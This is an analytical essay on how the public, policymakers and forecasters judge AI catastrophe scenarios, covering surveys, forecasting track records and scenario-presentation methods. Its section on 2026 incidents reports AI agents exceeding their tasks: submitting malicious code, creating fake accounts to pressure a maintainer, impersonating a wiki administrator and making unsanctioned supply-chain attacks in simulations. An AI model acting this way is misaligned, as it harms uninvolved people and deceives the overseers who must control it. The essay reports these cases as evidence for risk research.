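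Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks and benefits.

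People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

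Participants in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than present harms but about equally serious if they happened, so they could evidently separate likelihood from severity. The headlines made only a small difference, so a single news story probably won't persuade many sceptics.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether existential-risk stories affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts. A legislator might stay just as worried about biased software and still devote the year's only AI bill to superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions a related complaint, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

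People can also think a catastrophe is likely without treating it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 American voters from May and June 2026, about 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Respondents may have used "likely" loosely, or thought that neither party would do anything about the risk.

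Few people seem to think of AI as a likely cause of extinction unprompted. Rethink Priorities describes a study that asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. These figures are lower than the 27%, as availability would predict, although the two surveys asked different questions at different times.

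A question about extinction may act as a short scenario. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

### What policymakers have said

Some senior politicians have repeated warnings of extinction in public. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke of the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain's House of Lords was more sceptical. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and gave priority to near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords also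 said that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out.

Douthat (2025) asked US Vice President JD Vance about the effects of AI in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview published on 21 May 2025. Vance said he worried about such things and had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, a reference to *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

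Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told AXRP that a story can feel "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. Vance's remarks show that the story reached a very senior reader and that he was willing to discuss losing control of AI, but not that he found takeover plausible or that the story changed his mind. Douthat's questions also shaped Vance's answers. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out that Douthat said he did not want to talk about existential risk when he first raised the downsides of AI.

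In a more recent podcast, Vance said there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) connects this with his unease about treating AI as a person, and contrasts it with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. Vance was expressing dislike of certain practices, not judging any of the three scenarios.

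The best-documented attempt to tell legislators about AI takeover is by ControlAI, a campaign group. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), the group began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, briefed them individually on extinction risk and asked them to publicly support binding regulation. By its own count, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year, and more than 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition. It also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

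These numbers are evidence that politicians don't find takeover too silly to discuss. But the politicians who agreed to a briefing may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues, and nobody briefed a comparable group on misuse or gradual disempowerment. The coalition recognises superintelligence as a national security threat, a description that a politician worried mainly about terrorists or foreign governments could also accept.

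In September 2026, Common Dreams reported on a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% of respondents and 63% of Republicans supported the bill. Voters might support it because they fear an AI takeover or losing their jobs.

### Why policymakers may have said it

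Politicians have many reasons to endorse or avoid a scenario. Von der Leyen might have believed the warning or used it to build support for regulation. Vance might have doubted that a pause was possible, or avoided an answer that would upset voters, donors or colleagues. Their statements fit all of these explanations.

Guesses about motives can easily be wrong. Bareis and colleagues suggest that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. That claim fits poorly with an administration that has argued for deregulation. Testing such claims would require comparing private records, such as briefing notes and internal advice, with the politicians' public statements.

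### Explanations other than bias

Audiences may differ because they have different evidence. People have carried out terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, so a security official who ranks misuse first for the next five years may be right. Surveys that rank misuse above takeover therefore can't show that anyone has made a mistake.

Wishes and interests also seem to matter. Field asked his experts when humanity should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Either their hopes influenced their answers to this technical question, or people who trust the off switch reasonably see less cause for delay.

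Trust affects which speakers people believe. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than average. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that wealthier people trust institutions more because the system appears to work for them. A distrustful listener might discount a company's reassurances about AI takeover, or dismiss its warnings as advertising for a powerful product.

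An experiment could separate the effect of the storytelling from differences in people's values and evidence. Researchers could measure people's trust, politics and knowledge of AI, then randomly assign each person to read a takeover, misuse or gradual disempowerment scenario with the same length, date and death toll. Each person would rate how plausible the scenario seemed and how probable its outcome was. The researchers could also add a named villain or a dramatic final day to some versions without making the outcome any more likely. If people found those versions more believable, differences in values or evidence could not explain the increase, because random assignment would have spread them roughly evenly across the groups.

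## How past judgments about AI compare with events

No one can yet check a judgment about AI catastrophe against the outcome. But people have made many predictions about what AI would be able to do by a given date, and enough of those dates have passed to show how well they judged what was plausible. The predictions include both large overestimates and large underestimates of AI's abilities.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

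Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events in world politics. They answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

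The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI results that did happen, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
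| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens, since one in ten such events should. Four unlikely events in a row are much stronger evidence of a mistake. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four results, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. But the results were not independent, because faster progress in language models would have made all of them more likely. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters probably made one large mistake about the pace of AI that affected all four forecasts.

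The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the participants did not underestimate new technology in general.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who judged plausibility entirely by the past would therefore have done well in the tournament overall but missed what happened in AI.

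Experts have overestimated the pace of AI progress as well as underestimated it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier expert survey and found that six milestones had arrived later than the experts predicted and six earlier, mostly by small margins.

More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given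 AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like these by the end of 2027.

Even people who follow AI progress closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, the best model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a median forecast that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

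### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including one that AI agents would appear but struggle to attract wide use.

The scenario's accuracy varied. In the scenario, the best score on a set of real software problems rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario also had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

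*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap would take place after about 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The team had an interest in the result because it was grading its own predictions, but it chose the less flattering of two averaging methods. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, so it averaged within categories first. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75%. The team also admitted that one passage it marked as correct had already been true at publication.

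The team's timelines lengthened during 2025, and in January 2026 the news site TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expected events to take longer. Within months, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's forecasts slightly again.

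The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

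All the forecasters on the team now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

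Events have not tested these new forecasts. The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely agreed with METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are reading too much into them. Faster AI research shows that AI can help with AI research, but not that the resulting systems will master subjects in which data is hard to collect, which is what people who expect slow progress mainly doubt. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates these two questions but thinks the findings are moderate evidence for a runaway acceleration as well. Tadepalli is right that the findings do not resolve the doubt about subjects with hard-to-collect data, but anyone who had also doubted that AI could speed up AI research now has much less reason to.

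The scenario looked too fast in January 2026 and, on one important measure, too slow in November. Someone who rejected it in January because its authors had moved their dates would have had a fair reason, though one that held for less than a year.

### Marcus's doubts about agents

In 2025 Marcus argued that *AI 2027* was already going wrong in its first year. He saw only a small chance that reliable agents would be truly advancing AI research by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's grading mostly supports that forecast, finding that AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

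Marcus's longer-term forecast was much less accurate. He expected agents of this kind to remain in a phase of "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. About a year and a half later, by METR's estimate, AI was substantially speeding up research at a leading company. According to Todd, Marcus also called former Google head Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction about AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy."

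Marcus's error about mathematics is odd, because he had pointed out that AI trains well on problems whose answers a computer can check. The advances in mathematics and software do not settle his doubt about other subjects, a doubt similar to Tadepalli's.

### Predictions that came too early

Confident predictions of rapid progress have failed since the field began. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a hobby website, lists a 1965 claim by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Also in 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine before 2000. Marcus's favourite example is the driverless car. In 2012 people heard that everyone would have one by 2017, but in 2025 driverless cars were running in only about 10 of the world's 20,000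 cities.

In another well-known case, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at reading medical scans. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives this prediction a deadline of 2021 and marks it as missed. By August 2026 the site had settled five predictions, four of them as wrong. The other three wrong predictions were that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that agents would join the workforce. The one correct prediction was of the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

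The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its record is weak evidence about forecasts in general. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has a better record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. Even this record is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult each prediction was, because a forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only events that are certain to happen.

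Some careful researchers also overestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps with AI completing eight-hour software tasks by August. Progress was faster than in earlier years, but the jump he had considered possible did not happen.

It matters whether a prediction was late or simply wrong. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Simon's claim, by contrast, is four decades overdue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the opposite error in 2009, when he said that superhuman AI was plausibly thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, he admits that he should have taken much earlier dates more seriously.

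Most recent underestimates concern tests and problems with checkable answers. Many overestimates concern whole jobs, in which a machine also has to deal with rare situations, other people and the law. Todd notes that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. Driverless cars and computers that read scans may have seemed closer than they were because people can easily picture them without picturing most of the obstacles.

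This pattern gives some reason to expect gradual disempowerment to take longer than a story about it suggests, because disempowerment requires AI to replace people throughout society. The pattern is less reassuring about takeover or misuse, because a system that can break into computers might do great harm without replacing any workers.

### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, people judging a takeover scenario had hardly any real cases of AI systems acting against people's wishes. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had internet access and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake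 accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

One innocent explanation is that the model thought the people were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and found that the model often reasoned this way, but gave invalid justifications for it. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people, so the explanation covers only some of the behaviour. Models from other companies gave similar results, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model made such attacks more often than two earlier ones.

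In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. In some edits, they imitated the name of the site's administrator. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to calling such agents rogue because doing so treats software as a person and hides other important issues, including that OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki for months without disclosing it.

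The table compares these cases with steps that takeover scenarios commonly include.

| Step | Evidence from these incidents |
|---|---|
| AI exceeds the limits of its task | Good: several models, in real and simulated settings |
| AI deceives people | Some: fake accounts and a copied identity |
| AI agents cooperate without permission | Some: the wiki |
| AI pursues lasting goals of its own | None: the agents were working on tasks that people had set |
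| AI keeps control while people try to stop it | None: AISI contained its incident quickly |

The incidents are also relevant to misuse, because a criminal could deliberately ask an AI for the same kind of attack. They don't show whether anyone could use such an attack to cause mass harm, and they provide almost no evidence about gradual disempowerment.

How much an incident should change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover depends on how likely she thinks such incidents are even if no takeover is coming. Suppose she starts at 5% and thinks they are twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises her estimate to about 9.5%. If she thinks careless testing would make such incidents just as likely either way, her estimate should stay at 5%. A memorable story about fake accounts could easily raise people's estimates by more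 than either calculation justifies.

### From capability to catastrophe

Someone who underestimated what AI could do has not necessarily underestimated the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

Progress in AI capability settles only part of the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Suppose one of them reached that figure by giving extremely powerful AI a 40% chance, and extinction a 0.95% chance if such AI arrived. If recent progress convinces her that powerful AI is certain, her estimate rises only to 0.95%. Her second number depends on her views about what AI systems would want and how people would respond, which an AI system's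 medal in a mathematics competition does not measure.

The two numbers are partly connected, though. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2060, people will have had much less time to learn how to control it, so a forecaster who was wrong about the speed has some reason to reconsider the danger too. The tournament's next set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

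### The defence of scepticism

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for any of these long-term estimates. Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that extinction caused by AI resembles no past event, and that there is no reliable theory for calculating its probability, as there is for asteroid impacts. Estimates therefore depend on judgment, which varies widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero.

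A good track record would not solve this problem, because a forecaster could overstate the probability of every remote danger a thousandfold and still have one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. If both answer the same questions, it would still take roughly 100,000 forecasts, whereas the tournament had 172.

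They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. If it bans the open release of AI models, the companies and researchers affected can reasonably ask for more than an expert's hunch.

Ordinary listeners have a similar defence. Few of them can check an argument about machine goals, and clever people have made many alarming arguments that turned out to be false. Suppose only 1 in 100 such arguments is sound, and a listener finds 90% of the sound ones convincing but also half of the unsound ones. When an argument convinces her, the chance that it is sound is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.495), or about 1.8%. She is right to give little weight to feeling convinced, and anyone who calls her closed-minded is wrong. But when the claim is about human extinction, a 1.8% chance is high enough to justify asking people with the right training to check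 the argument.

Without a reference class, past events can't support an estimate of 0.01% any more than one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare estimates like 10% to a bare prediction that aliens will land, which no government would act on. The comparison works because readers already think a landing very unlikely, with reasons such as the absence of any sign of aliens. Several companies, by contrast, are openly trying to build AI that surpasses humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it. That may be true, but in the tournament even the experts underestimated AI.

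This reply weakens their political argument less than their statistical one. A state needs stronger reasons to forbid something than to leave it alone, so not knowing the risk is a stronger objection to a ban than to a rule requiring companies to report incidents like AISI's.

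## How catastrophe scenarios could be presented

Someone presenting an AI scenario may want attention (people hear the scenario out and remember it), persuasion (they change their minds or support a policy) or accuracy (their estimates move closer to the real risk). A format that helps with one aim can hurt another. For example, a gripping story can hold readers' attention but leave them more worried than the evidence warrants. Few experiments have measured accuracy, and none can yet measure it for AI catastrophe, so evidence about accuracy has to come from forecasts on other topics.

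### Several futures instead of one

Readers who see only one scenario easily fixate on the path it describes. One remedy is to publish several conflicting scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five. In Plateau, AI runs into technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable AI agents and come to dominate the market. In Diplomacy, a major incident slows development. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete, and in Take-off, AI automates AI research. Each scenario has two endings. Plateau, for example, can end with cheap, useful AI on people's own phones, or with a wave of cyberattacks after someone strips the safeguards from an open model.

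The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. It discarded any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it left out the case where powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, but a reader who takes the five scenarios as a fair sample of possible futures could worry too much about open models. The Centre also chose not to give likelihoods, so a reader could assume that all five are equally likely.

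Showing experts several scenarios does seem to change what they recommend. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops in which transport experts judged real investments, such as highways and ports, over the next thirty years. After working through one scenario, experts judged investments more favorably if they were useful in it and less favorably if they were not. They then saw how the investments fared in the other scenarios. By the end, experts had changed their recommendation or their confidence in it for 55% of judgments in one workshop and 69% in another. Average confidence hardly changed, but the experts came to prefer more flexible investments.

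The workshops were used for real planning, so Phadnis and colleagues could not include a control group. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. In two earlier experiments with students, confidence fell in one and rose in the other.

The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to about 100% before they imagined many possible futures for Canada and 158% afterward, and they raised their estimates for events that never happened (Econlib, 2006).

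Training people to use scenarios improved their forecasts in a geopolitical tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, 45 minutes in probability, or no training. They scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in a question's first week scored an average of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Over the first year, forecasts were more accurate with scenario training than with no training, and most accurate with probability training.

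The scenario training may have helped because it included a warning about Tetlock's problem. It taught people to imagine more futures while keeping the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from adding up to more than 100%. AI scenarios could be presented the same way, with a probability for each and some probability left for futures outside the set. But the tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average, so its results may not hold for events decades away.

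### Reasons the outcome might not happen

Explaining a second outcome can undo the extra belief that comes from explaining the first. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested this remedy on 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season. All of them read about the seven teams in a division. Some then imagined that the Montreal Expos had finished first and wrote down what might explain it. Some of those fans also explained a win by another team. The table shows the average chance each group then gave the Expos.

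| What participants explained | Chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| A win by the Expos | 68.6% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51.4% |
| The Expos, then a team they chose | 45.1% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

The Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last. Explaining a win by them made no reliable difference, apparently because people who struggle to come up with a convincing alternative conclude that there isn't one. But the second explanation doesn't have to be the opposite of the first. In another experiment, people who explained a convincing win by a football team and then a narrow win by the same team also returned to the level of those who had explained nothing.

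An estimate that returns to that level can still be wrong. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who went on to win the division, slightly higher. If the Phillies also had a 46% chance, only 8% remained for the other five teams.

For an AI workshop, these results suggest asking participants to explain an alternative outcome that they already find somewhat plausible. Someone convinced that a takeover is coming may find it absurd that AI progress will stop, so explaining that outcome could leave her as convinced as before. She might find it easier to explain how a company catches a dangerous system in time. Likewise, a sceptic who has spent an hour explaining why AI will stay under control could explain one failure she finds believable.

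The number of alternatives people are asked for also matters. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) describes an experiment in which people listed ways a nineteenth-century war could have ended differently. Listing two made the actual result seem less inevitable, but listing ten made it seem more inevitable, because ten were hard to find. In the paper's own experiment, finding alternatives easily improved people's judgments even on an unrelated subject, but only if they had little need for order and predictability. A workshop leader should therefore probably ask for two reasons why a takeover would fail rather than ten.

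The effects of training may last longer than those of a single exercise. A warning alone did not help the students who estimated causes of death. Sellier and colleagues (2019) studied games that combine a warning with practice and personal feedback. Players made better decisions in a later business case, apparently because they searched less for evidence that confirmed their first idea. Such games take far more time than most audiences will give to a scenario.

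### Working backwards from a catastrophe

A group can also start with the outcome and work backward. The leader says that it is 2045 and humans have lost control of AI, and asks how it happened. This exercise is meant to correct a different mistake, overlooking ways an outcome could happen.

*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* gives a reason to expect that audiences will consider more causes if they are told the outcome first and asked to explain it. In one study with medical professionals and two with undergraduates, people neglected other possible causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from the effect back to its cause. If you ask an official whether an AI system that copies itself would lead to a loss of control, she may think only about copying. If you tell her that control is already lost and ask why, she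 may also think of a general who trusted the system too much or a government that could no longer run its hospitals without it. The studies covered topics such as mental illness and people's goals, and nobody seems to have repeated them with distant catastrophes.

Working backwards from a catastrophe has a serious drawback. Hirt and Markman gave baseball fans almost exactly this task when they asked them to explain an Expos win, and those fans' estimates were 23 points higher than those of fans who explained nothing. A group that works backwards will probably find more routes to catastrophe but also believe in them too readily. It could reduce this bias by using the exercise only to collect routes and leaving the estimates to people who did not take part.

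A presentation could also work backwards from success. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, calls descriptions of how humanity avoids catastrophe "theories of victory" and notes that people have written far fewer of them than descriptions of disaster. It argues that planning to reach one particular outcome is easier than planning to avoid many.

### An argument beside the story

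A story doesn't show which of its events are necessary or how sure its writer is of each. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, acknowledges this. A sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would read oddly in a story, so the team put such information in footnotes and expandable boxes.

A more thorough solution is to print a short step-by-step argument next to the story, with a probability for each necessary step and the overall probability written as a count, such as 10 in 100. Readers who doubt the story could then say which step they reject.

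Some researchers draw the argument as a map. Convergence Analysis describes one by Clarke and colleagues that links 26 factors affecting the risk of an existential catastrophe. A user can represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects through the map. But such a map takes a lot of work, and it may miss how a complicated system behaves as a whole.

No experiment appears to have tested whether readers judge a scenario's outcome more accurately when an argument accompanies it. Probability training worked in the tournament, which is encouraging, but it taught people to use past cases and average several estimates, and AI catastrophe has few past cases. An argument also holds readers' attention less well than a story. Readers short of time may skip it, and those who read it can still be misled if its list of routes to the outcome is incomplete.

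### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Anyone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious opportunity. The method is meant to catch vague proposals that sound good because nobody has worked out the details.

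Suppose a government plans to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. A writer describing this scenario has to say which jobs those workers move into. If AI can already do all office work, they might become plumbers or electricians, but then the writer has to say how long AI will take to design robots for those trades. The plan could still work if that takes decades, an assumption that people can now debate.

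The team found a gap in its plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to pause AI development early in a scenario, but realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying. It went back and added a crash programme to develop the technology to do so. This change also altered the team's policy priorities.

In another example, the team considers a law that makes AI companies pay for harm their systems cause. When the committee in *AI 2027* votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, the threat of a lawsuit seems unlikely to decide the vote. According to the post, though, such a law could do more in a scenario about misuse, where courts survive to enforce it. How well a policy performs therefore depends heavily on which scenario its critic considers plausible, and a critic who tests it only against the scenario she favours may reject a useful law.

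In a post, the AI Futures Project acknowledges other drawbacks of writing detailed scenarios. Writers can gain false confidence while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. They can become attached to one path, which the project calls perhaps the biggest risk, and overestimate its likelihood because they can imagine it easily. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, and busy policymakers may not have time to read a story. The project's suggested remedies include outside reviewers, a short list of the main ideas, and policies that would also work in other futures.

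The post claims that scenario scrutiny still reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. That may be true for a practiced team, but the only evidence is the team's own experience. Scenario scrutiny is also much better at exposing a bad plan than at confirming a good one. The team compares a successful scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is necessary but not enough to win the contract.

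### Role-playing exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play out a scenario. In Intelligence Rising, for example, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Each team chooses its moves, and the organisers decide what happens as a result.

The exercise is meant to counter the "fallacy of initiative", the habit of imagining an opponent who barely reacts. Someone writing a scenario alone can easily have China accept a treaty to move the plot along, but a person playing China will look for a way around it. The AI Futures Project values its own tabletop exercise because all the players pursue the interests of their roles.

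Real leaders may be less consistent. A commenter on the post objected that some act on ego or whim, and that a public insult could change a country's AI policy even if its interests stayed the same. Human players have some advantage over a writer who assumes that everyone is rational, because players can lose their tempers.

A tabletop exercise is probably good at holding attention, because players remember losing control of the world in the game. That memory could also make a real takeover seem more likely to them. If eight games out of ten end in catastrophe, the result reflects the rules and the organisers' assumptions much more than the real risk. No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether playing makes people better forecasters.

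### Stories about the listener's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to make distant risks feel personal. In two experiments published that October, participants answered questions about their lives, and a system of AI agents wrote the opening of a story in which a future event affected them. Participants continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases, and they accepted about 17% of the suggestions.

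In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the personal stories were about cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the other, with 894 people, they were about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some people read a story by an expert on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the personal stories scored, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

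| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
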